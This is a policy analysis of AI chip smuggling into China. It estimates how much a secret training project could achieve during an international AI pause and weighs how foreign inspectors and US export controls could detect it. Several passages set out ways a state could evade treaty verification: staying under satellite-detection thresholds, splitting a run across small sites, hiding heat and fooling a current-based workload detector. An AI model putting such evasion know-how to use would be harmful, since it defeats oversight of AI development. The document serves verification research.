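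Unlike criminal cases, trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. Customs agencies record the value of the computers that cross their borders and the declared countries of origin and destination. If a country imports far more AI servers than its data centres could hold, the surplus has probably gone elsewhere. Analysts can also compare Malaysia's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Malaysia. A large and lasting mismatch, or a sudden jump in trade after a new export control, would be a reason to investigate.

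Turning such a surplus into a number of smuggled chips is much harder, because customs categories are broad and generally do not give the model of chip inside a server. The estimate depends heavily on the model. At the prices in Epoch AI's database, $1 billion buys about 40,000 H100e in the form of H100s but about 65,000 H100e in a mix of mainly B200s. The categories can also include servers that export controls do not cover.

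Smuggling routes also make export data harder to interpret. In the Super Micro case, many of the servers allegedly travelled from the United States to Taiwan, then to Southeast Asia and finally to China, so adding up every country's exports could count one server three times. The last leg might not be recorded as a shipment of servers, because prosecutors say the group hid them in unmarked boxes. A country's recorded exports to China could therefore understate smuggling by missing disguised servers. They could also overstate it by including legal equipment.

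Imports that seem too large for a country's data centres also do not prove that the chips have left, because a company may be storing them for an unfinished building. Nvidia says, for example, that it found Megaspeed's missing chips in additional warehouses. Trade data are most useful for setting a rough upper limit on smuggling and helping investigators decide where to look. A claim of 1.5 gigawatts deserves more weight than the estimates based on cases only if sales records or site visits support it.

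### Smuggling in 2026

Epoch AI's total stops at the end of 2025. Since then, the arrests in the Super Micro case and the attention to Megaspeed have disrupted two of the largest alleged routes, and licensed H200 sales have given some Chinese companies a legal alternative. Epoch AI suggested in April that both changes might affect the trade, but it did not forecast how much.

Other factors favoured smugglers. The best Blackwell chips remained illegal to sell to China, so buyers who wanted them still had a reason to use the black market. Until the new rules of 16 November, sellers could also ship AI chips to much of Southeast Asia without a licence. The California and Taiwan cases show that prosecutors were still finding new schemes, though cases made public in 2026 may involve chips shipped earlier.

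If smuggling stopped on 1 January 2026, China would have 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips, less any that have since failed. If it continued at Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, 480,000 H100e a year, another 440,000 would have arrived by the end of November, for a total of 1.1 million. The true figure could lie outside this range, because the starting estimate is so uncertain and smuggling may have grown. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because smugglers moved to more powerful chips.

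## What tens of thousands of chips in one data centre could do during a pause

Smugglers may have brought hundreds of thousands of H100e into China, but the national total is a poor guide to what any one developer can do. If 50 companies each own 1,000 H100s, each could train a modest model in 90 days, using slightly less computation than DeepSeek-V3's final training run. A single laboratory with all 50,000 chips could train one model in the same time with about 40 times the computation of that run.

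CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs to gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up, and doesn't need to match the American total. It estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, or roughly 2 per cent of China's estimated stock.

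CSIS expects this strategy to work only for a while. By 2030 a single frontier model could require millions of chips, more than China could assemble from smuggling, legal imports and its own factories. But if a pause stopped American companies from training larger models, the number of chips China needed to match them would stop rising, and better algorithms would gradually reduce it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, was an early statement of the idea. In it, the Chinese government brings its leading AI researchers together and sends most new chips to a single development zone beside a nuclear power station. Someone who worked on the forecast wrote, in a comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, that it included smuggled chips and still put China significantly behind the United States in compute in 2027.

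### A 90-day training run

Suppose that a secret project has 50,000 H100s. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If they achieve 35 per cent of their rated speed, 90 days of training comes to:

50,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.36 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At 1.3 to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw 65 to 70 megawatts.

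The 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not at first find at Megaspeed would do more, since they come to 111,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count:

111,000 H100e × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If these chips used as much power per H100e as the servers in the Super Micro case, they would draw at least 80 megawatts. Nobody has shown that they reached China, so they only illustrate how much compute one missing consignment could contain.

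Both results depend heavily on the training speed the site achieves. At 20 per cent of rated speed, the first project would reach only 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues make the more pessimistic assumption of 8-bit training at half the rated speed, which would nearly triple both totals, to about 3.8 × 10²⁶ and 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Even the poorly run site would use 78 times the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty's ban begins. None of these runs would break the limit in the proposals that set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, but the project would still violate any duty to declare the site.

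### How the site would compare with the largest in 2026

AI companies rarely publish the size of their biggest training runs, so the capacity of their data centres is a better guide to what they can do. The table shows how much computation the two hypothetical projects and three real sites could each do in 90 days, assuming they run at 35 per cent of rated speed.

| Site | H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
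|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical project with 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Hypothetical project with Megaspeed's missing chips | 111,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Meta Prometheus, May 2026 | 760,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |

The smaller project would have less than 5 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and the larger one about 10 per cent. Both would be big by Chinese standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of Horinger from satellite images of its cooling equipment and from Huawei's chip sales. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

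Estimates for Chinese sites are rough. Cottier and Bye's 90 per cent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. They count Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's own disclosures, but DeepSeek's researchers measured about 0.6. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e. By July, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) put it at 32,000, assuming the site uses the much weaker H20.

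China may also soon have a larger site. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* reports that the AI company Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. The article cites a Bloomberg report with a single unnamed source.

The few training runs whose size is public suggest that 50,000 chips is a realistic number for a serious project. xAI used around 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3, one of the most advanced models of 2025. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

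The secret project would be about two years behind the frontier in size. A site with 111,000 H100e would have been the largest in the world in late 2024, but the largest site's capacity has since doubled about every seven months. A pause would stop American companies from using this growing capacity to train larger models, which would give a smaller project time to catch up.

How long the secret project would need to catch up depends on its algorithms. Suppose the best American model at the start of the pause took 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, or 90 days on Colossus 2. If the project improved its algorithms threefold in the first year, it could then match that model with 10²⁷ FLOP. With 111,000 H100e, this would take ten months, so the project would catch up after a little less than two years. With 50,000 H100s, it would do better to spend longer improving its algorithms before training, and would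 catch up after about two and a half years.

The threefold rate is probably too high for the project. It reflects the work of developers all over the world, who learn from each other and test ideas on many more chips. A secret laboratory would have to make most of the advances itself, and would use some of its chips for experiments. But it might start from an existing Chinese model only a few months behind the American ones, and improving that model could take much less computation than training a new one. On these numbers, a project of this size would have little time to overtake anyone during a six-month pause, but plenty during a five-year one.

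### AI research at the site

The project could spend its 90 days on many experiments instead of a single model. With 50,000 H100s, it could repeat a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's about every two days, changing the method each time. It could also run 50 smaller experiments at once, each on 1,000 chips. Findings from either approach would make the eventual large run more efficient.

It could also run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as programming with little supervision. A rough calculation gives the scale. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and need about two operations per token for each parameter they use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so assume that they reach only 10 per cent of their rated speed:

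50,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.10 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token) = 25 million tokens per second

If each agent produced 50 tokens a second, the site could run 500,000 agents at once. Larger models and longer tasks would reduce that number considerably, but even a tenth of it would be 50,000 agents running continuously.

These agents would not be equivalent to 50,000 human researchers, because they would compete for chips with the experiments needed to test their ideas. How much they achieved would also depend on how good the model was. But if Amodei is right about how much AI now speeds up its own development, a hidden site could be more dangerous if used for research than for one big training run.

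### The plans for western China

The closest thing to a real plan for such a site became public in July 2025. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* examined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings describing 39 data centre projects in China's western deserts, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. They were to hold more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. About 70 per cent of the capacity, or about 80,500 chips, would go into one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. That many chips could do about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

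Nothing in the filings showed where the chips would come from. US companies needed licences to sell them to China, and Washington had granted none. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed or could amass 115,000 banned chips, or that anyone had gathered smaller numbers in central locations. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg that they knew of no smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 chips and send them to one place.

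Part of that doubt now looks weaker. Two senior Biden administration officials had put the number of banned chips in China at about 25,000, but Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 for 2024 alone. In the Super Micro case, a single buyer allegedly had about 80,000 chips. The investigators also doubted that anyone was sending the chips to one place, and that doubt remains.

Construction in Yiwu has continued, on a smaller scale than the filings described. The state newspaper *Xinjiang Daily* reported that by the end of January 2026 the county's computing zone had 7,500 petaflops in use and another 14,500 that companies were still connecting. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total of 22,000 petaflops equals 11,000 H100e if officials count 8-bit operations, or 22,000 if they count 16-bit operations. The main building has a planned capacity of more than 60,000 petaflops, which would be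 30,000 to 60,000 H100e. These figures could include any make of chip, so they do not show that the banned Nvidia chips arrived.

The zone also looks more like a business park than a national laboratory. Yu counted 17 computing companies there. A local official told Xinhua, the state news agency, that three clients were competing for one server company's capacity (*Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub*, 2026). Chips that belong to different companies and serve different customers do not form a single training cluster, even in the same building. Epoch AI likewise notes that it counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

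Larger clusters may follow. In June 2026 Chongqing, which uses computing capacity in Xinjiang, published a plan to support clusters of 10,000 chips at its base there. Under the plan, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), companies are expected to take part on market terms. A cluster of 10,000 chips would still be well short of 50,000 chips under one laboratory's control.

### How hard would it be to gather the chips?

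Many smuggled chips are probably in small batches. If a typical order is 200 or 300 chips, a project would have to buy out about 200 customers to collect 50,000. Ownership of the industry is also scattered. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a study by an intelligence company and an American non-profit, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres and 856 organisations involved in building them. A project would find it much easier to start with one or two large consignments, or to place its own orders.

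The cost is unlikely to stop a government. At about $31,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.6 billion. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Even at double the price, the total would be about half the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives as the capital cost of the Horinger site.

Beijing could also order companies to hand over their chips, but this would involve many owners, whose customers would notice when their service stopped. Renting whole data centres from state-owned companies would be easier and less noticeable. China already has a policy of pooling compute. CSIS describes a national network, launched in 2022, that is meant to share computing capacity across the country. However, a network that can send jobs to many data centres is not the same as one large cluster, and local compliance has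 been imperfect. Strider and SCSP infer from the stricter wording of a 2023 directive that earlier construction may not have followed the central government's plan.

Mixed hardware can also slow training, because chips wait for one another and a few slow ones can hold up thousands of fast ones. A chip count can overstate a mixed cluster's computing power. Tom's Hardware describes the cluster behind DeepSeek's R1 model as 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Because an H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's 8-bit speed, those 50,000 chips are equivalent to fewer than 25,000 H100s.

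A project could work around this by giving each type of chip a different job. The H100s and B200s could do the training. The H20 is slow at training, but it has more memory than the H100, and faster memory, which makes it useful for running agents. Adding Huawei's chips would be harder because they need different software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Yu reports that firms at another computing park in Xinjiang were already connecting systems with different kinds of hardware early in 2026.

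The chips would also need a fast network and a supply of spare parts. Nvidia's specialists usually help customers set up clusters of thousands of chips, but the company says it gives no support for restricted products in China. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports Nvidia's warning that smuggled products are unsuitable for large, efficient data centres. The problem is real, although Nvidia has a reason to play down what smuggled chips can do. If 10 per cent of the chips failed each year, a site with 50,000 would lose about 1,200 in a 90-day run and would have to keep replacements or take parts from broken servers.

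Chinese engineers have experience with such problems. Z.ai reportedly has several clusters of more than 10,000 Chinese chips, and Meituan says it has used 50,000. A secret project without Nvidia's help would probably run less efficiently than an American one, and its first attempts may be closer to the 20 per cent case above. The lower efficiency would delay the project by months but would not prevent it.

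Electricity is the smallest obstacle. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid construction of power plants as its main strength in AI. In Inner Mongolia alone, computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years to 363,000 petaflops, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). The energy company Envision opened a campus there in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The hypothetical project would need about 4 per cent of that capacity.

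Smuggled chips also need less power than the alternatives. To get 111,000 H100e, the project would need about 80 to 100 megawatts if it used mostly B200s. Huawei's chips would need more than 230 megawatts at the ratio of computing capacity to power that Epoch AI gives for Horinger, and H20s would need almost 590 at the ratio for Zhangbei. A site that needs more power has to be larger, so foreign intelligence agencies might notice it more easily.

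Time could be a bigger constraint than power. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. The site took another 14 months to reach 81,000. A government that decided to cheat only after signing an agreement would lose about two years if it built a site from scratch. Using a finished building could save most of that time, since Epoch AI allows about three months to install the servers.

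Together, these obstacles make a 50,000-chip project slower and less efficient than the simple arithmetic suggests, but none of them rules it out. The largest uncertainty is whether Beijing would concentrate its chips. Companies that already earn money from them would object, and there is no public evidence that such a site exists.

### Owned and rented chips

Today, Chinese developers may get more compute from rented chips than from smuggled ones. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out three weeks before the US rules of 16 November, which restrict large-scale rental. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, described the new measures as part of an effort to block smuggled chips, rented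 chips and distillation at once.

During a pause, smuggled chips would probably become more important than rented ones, because foreign operators could cut off rented chips within minutes, while smuggled chips inside China could keep running. A Chinese customer could still copy a partly trained model to China before the pause began, but would then need other chips to continue training it.

Rental is easy to cut off only where the host government cooperates. Chinese policy encourages companies to build computing facilities in countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and two of the data centres that Strider and SCSP identified are in Indonesia and the Philippines. A Chinese owner would be less willing than a foreign cloud company to switch off its own data centre. An agreement would therefore need the support of the countries where the chips are,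 as well as the United States and China.

Huawei's chips would be as hard for a foreign government to switch off as smuggled ones. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that the company had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, or about 690,000 H100e at their conversion rate. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Smuggled Nvidia chips would still give a secret project better software and lower power use, and no one could tell from Huawei's sales records that they were missing.

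## Whether an undeclared data centre would be found

A secret site with 50,000 H100s would draw 65 to 70 megawatts, and nearly all of it would leave the building as heat. The site would also need workers to build or convert it, deliveries of cooling and networking equipment, and technicians to keep it running. Foreign governments could look for any of these signs, but it is hard to say how well they would do, because the published evidence comes mostly from calculations and from data centres that nobody was trying to hide. There is no well-known case of one government finding another's secret AI data centre.

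### Construction, heat and power

Construction is the earliest sign of a data centre. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the start of land clearing and the opening of the first building, which gave satellites plenty of time to photograph the work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, and could pick out specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. Most of this evidence never appears if the project moves into an existing building.

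Analysts can learn a lot about a site they already know about. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a data centre in Nebraska has computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. The estimate uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on chips. But Google was not hiding the site, and a secret project would not publish filings.

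Once a site is running, its cooling equipment is the best sign visible from above. In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this sign weakens as sites get smaller. Computers equivalent to 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they give off around 10 megawatts of heat and need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of towers beside a small building looks odd, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

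The table summarises their findings for sites that nobody has tried to conceal. The signs are stronger still at 100,000 H100e.

| Method | Access needed | 10,000 H100e (10 MW) | 1,000 H100e (1 MW) | 100 H100e (0.1 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Large cooling equipment stands out | Chillers resemble those of a hospital or supermarket | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
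| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly over | Same signs, in more detail | Same equipment, still ambiguous | Nothing distinctive |
| Electricity records | Help from the power company | Visible, but similar to a factory or cryptocurrency mine | Similar to a large hospital or cold store | Similar to millions of businesses |
| Documents and informants | Varies | Most traces | Fewer staff and fewer traces | Fewest traces |

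The 10-megawatt threshold for satellite detection comes from software that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. An intelligence agency might be able to find smaller sites.

Searching a whole country is harder than recognising a data centre in a picture. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or databases, and that there are many data centres below 100 megawatts. The hypothetical site with 50,000 H100s would be below that size. Software could probably recognise it in an image, but open-source researchers might never learn where to look. Governments could search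 more systematically, but if they screened 100,000 industrial buildings and the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 false alarms.

Electricity records could narrow the search, since data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Foreign inspectors would also need Chinese power companies to hand over accurate records, and those records would not cover a site that generated its own electricity.

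How much compute fits under a threshold in megawatts depends on the chips. Ten megawatts would run about 7,000 H100s. It would support 11,000 to 14,000 H100e in a cluster of mostly B200s, but fewer than 5,000 H100e of Huawei's chips at Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, if a cheat could keep obtaining new chips, a site just below the threshold could hold about four times as much compute after three years. Stopping the supply of new chips would prevent this.

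Concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because heat is hard to mask, but they also describe ways to make it less visible. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a hidden data centre less likely on the seabed than underground or at a disguised site on land. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment could help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby. Intercepting communications might reveal little, because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

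### Purchases, staff and informants

Besides chips, a training cluster needs network switches, chillers and other equipment. Teague and colleagues cite a design in which 8,192 chips require 292 network switches. At the same ratio, 50,000 chips would need about 1,800. Orders on this scale could attract attention, but ordinary data centres also buy switches and chillers, and no one has established how large an order must be for investigators to notice it.

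Investigators have found chip purchases too small for any satellite to detect. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and formed part of much larger contracts.

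Journalists also found the planned data centres in western China through public documents. People familiar with US government investigations told Bloomberg that they had not known about those projects, according to Tom's Hardware. But the developers had filed ordinary investment approvals and tenders, which a project hiding from foreign inspectors would avoid filing. Customs records would not help find equipment made in China, and foreign governments cannot require Chinese banks to report suspicious payments to them.

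A secret site would be harder to run without people noticing. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 50,000 chips would have about one an hour. Software can handle some of these problems, but technicians have to clean or replace faulty parts by hand. The project would also need AI researchers, whose colleagues elsewhere might notice that they had stopped publishing or changed jobs.

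Any of these people could become an informant. If each of *n* people who know about the site has an independent chance *p* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a site has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, a site known to 200 people has an 18 per cent chance of exposure each year, and a site known to 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. These figures only illustrate why the number of people matters. Nobody knows the real chance per person for a secret Chinese project, and it could be far lower among staff chosen for their loyalty.

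Rewards can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. American law protected those whistleblowers, whereas a Chinese engineer would be taking a much greater risk. Regular interviews could give staff a safer way to talk, but a government can keep anyone the inspectors don't know about off the interview list.

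*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. The human methods need little new technology and could start quickly, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how well they keep the secret.

### Chips that researchers cannot trace

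Investigators can also work from the number of chips made. Of 20.2 million chips, researchers could not trace 4.5 million to a particular company. They attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million have other owners, some of them small companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling of a million chips in one hidden cluster assumes that further work would trace most of the 4.5 million.

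Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. The ceiling is about twice the central estimate and close to the top of the interval. Adding the ceiling to the smuggling estimate could count some chips twice, because some smuggled chips may be among those without a known owner. Others may still count as the property of the foreign company that bought them.

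A million chips could also amount to much more than a million H100e. If they were the same mix as the chips Nvidia could not at first find at Megaspeed, they would come to about 2.2 million H100e. One project is very unlikely to hold every untraced chip in the world, so the ceiling mostly shows how little can be ruled out from the public count.

It is not a strict maximum either, because knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. It knew who owned almost 13 million more but had not publicly identified the sites that held them. Beijing could equip a secret project with chips from a well-known Chinese company, and the count would still list them as traced. Registering and inspecting declared chips would make this harder.

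Another estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for an international agreement. According to a comment on its post *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that both countries carry out their plans competently.

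Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the same percentages applied to that stock, they would amount to 22,000 to 308,000 H100e, a range that includes the sizes of both hypothetical projects discussed here. The estimate comes from modelling, and the post says team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

### Training spread over many small sites

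A project could avoid a large, conspicuous site by dividing its chips among smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be below the threshold in Clymer's test. The survey suggests that a government might accept a 30 per cent increase in cost to keep the run secret. If that increase were in time, a 90-day run would take 117 days.

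Companies have already trained models across several data centres. Google did so with early versions of Gemini, using its own fast network between large sites. This shows that the method works for a company operating openly, but not that a government could do the same with 20 secret sites. The survey predicted that the technique would improve, but said that its assessment was based on a cursory knowledge of the research.

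Splitting up the chips creates new risks for the cheat, because more buildings need supplies, more people know about them, and the sites have to exchange data over long distances. If inspectors had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the chance for each site was only 1 per cent, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 18 per cent. Finding one site might lead investigators to the others through shared suppliers or network links, but they might instead mistake it for a small, isolated violation.

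The survey concludes that governments should concentrate on tracking chips, while also watching for new data centres. Its reasons are that there are few factories to monitor and that a chip matters wherever it is installed. It adds that more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity at the time went to work other than AI, so inspectors who targeted buildings would visit many irrelevant ones. Tracking new chips from the factory would help much less in finding those that smugglers have already delivered. Investigators would still have to reconstruct old sales or find the data centres that hold these chips.

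### Finding a site and proving a violation

A satellite image can reveal a building without showing who uses it or what is inside. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as only a speculative user of even Google's own site in Omaha. A different assumption about the type of chip contributed to a fourfold change in the estimated compute at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei. A hidden cluster could also occupy part of a known data centre, where the cooling equipment would look normal.

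The proof inspectors need depends on the agreement. If it requires countries to declare all large clusters, inspectors who enter an undeclared site only need to count the chips. If it bans only certain training runs, they also have to establish what the chips were used for.

Measurements of electric current may help detect prohibited AI training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip while it was idle, training a model or running a finished one. A detection program learned only the current patterns of permitted activities, then flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the time segments that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways.

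The test used hardware that the researcher could reach, so it doesn't show whether a hidden building could be found. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the program could learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. An inspector might also arrive after a training run had ended, when current measurements could no longer reveal it.

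Inspectors will often have suspicious but inconclusive evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that they ask for an explanation first, then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or request a temporary shutdown. Governments could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. They could then act without proving what was inside the building, though they would first have to agree that the suspicion justified a visit. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China could veto that decision for a site on its territory.

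### Finding it in time

Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a country gains any meaningful advantage. Iran's Fordow uranium enrichment plant, built inside a mountain near Qom, is a useful precedent for how long discovery can take. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that construction began in the second half of 2007, but the agency had satellite images indicating that work was under way in 2006. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France exposed the plant in September 2009, days after Iran had admitted to the agency that it was building a new enrichment plant. Inspectors visited the next month.

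The public learned about Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow two to three years after work began, although Western intelligence agencies had known earlier. That was still before Iran started enriching uranium there, around the end of 2011. Fordow is only one case, and foreign agencies were already watching Iran closely. Known cases also leave out sites that nobody has found, so they may make discovery look quicker and more likely than it is.

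A data centre could start operating much sooner than Fordow did. A project that built a new site on Horinger's timetable could finish a 90-day training run about 23 months after clearing the land. One that used an existing building and installed the servers in three months could finish the run in six months. Finding the site after two or three years would be too late to prevent either run.

Detection might still come early enough to stop China from overtaking American developers. On the earlier assumptions, a project with 111,000 H100e would take almost two years to match the best American model, and one with 50,000 H100s would take about two and a half years. Inspectors who found the site after a year could stop the project well before it caught up. If they found it after three years, they could still shut down the chips, but the project could already have copied the finished model to another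 site.

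## Licences, inspections and prosecutions

Once smuggled chips are running in a Chinese data centre, the United States can do little about them. It has much more power before they arrive, because American companies design the chips, a few manufacturers build the servers, and US export law still applies when one foreign buyer resells the hardware to another. But the system relies heavily on sellers to judge their own customers, and both of the largest alleged smuggling schemes got past it.

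### From sale to sanction

An exporter first has to work out whether a sale needs a licence. If it does, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company is elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Megaspeed became a Singaporean company on paper that same month, which put it outside the requirement.

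Quartz (2026) reported that the licence requirement applies only to destinations outside the United States. A Chinese-owned company there can buy AI chips without a licence, because a domestic sale is not an export. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres was a primary supplier to Megaspeed. It would have needed a licence to send the chips to China, but until November 2026 it did not need one to send them to a Singaporean company.

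*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Chinese companies can also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. During a pause, Washington could order these data centres to shut down. The greater danger is that chips bought in the United States leave the country.

When a sale needs no licence, usually only the seller checks the buyer. By law, the seller may not knowingly sell chips that are going to a forbidden user, or ignore obvious warning signs. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider although the company had no experience running data centres. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

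After delivery, BIS can send an officer to see whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. These end-use checks depend on the host government's cooperation, and in China the commerce ministry must approve each visit. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly deceived a Commerce Department inspector with replica servers.

If BIS finds a violation, it can impose a fine of up to twice the transaction's value or take away a company's right to trade in American goods. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which has to prove that the defendants broke the law wilfully, and that takes time. Prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026, about ten months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China, and one of the three defendants has never appeared in court.

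### What BIS has to work with

BIS controls exports of AI chips, machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. Congress gave it $235 million for the financial year that ended in September 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The $235 million is less than half the value of the servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in about three weeks.

In 2025 the bureau had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and only one covered Southeast Asia. It received almost 38,000 licence applications in the 2023 financial year and took an average of 38 days to process each one. By August 2025, thousands of applications were waiting, and an American official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades. The rules of November 2026 will add applications for chips going to five more countries and applications from data centres that already serve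 Chinese customers.

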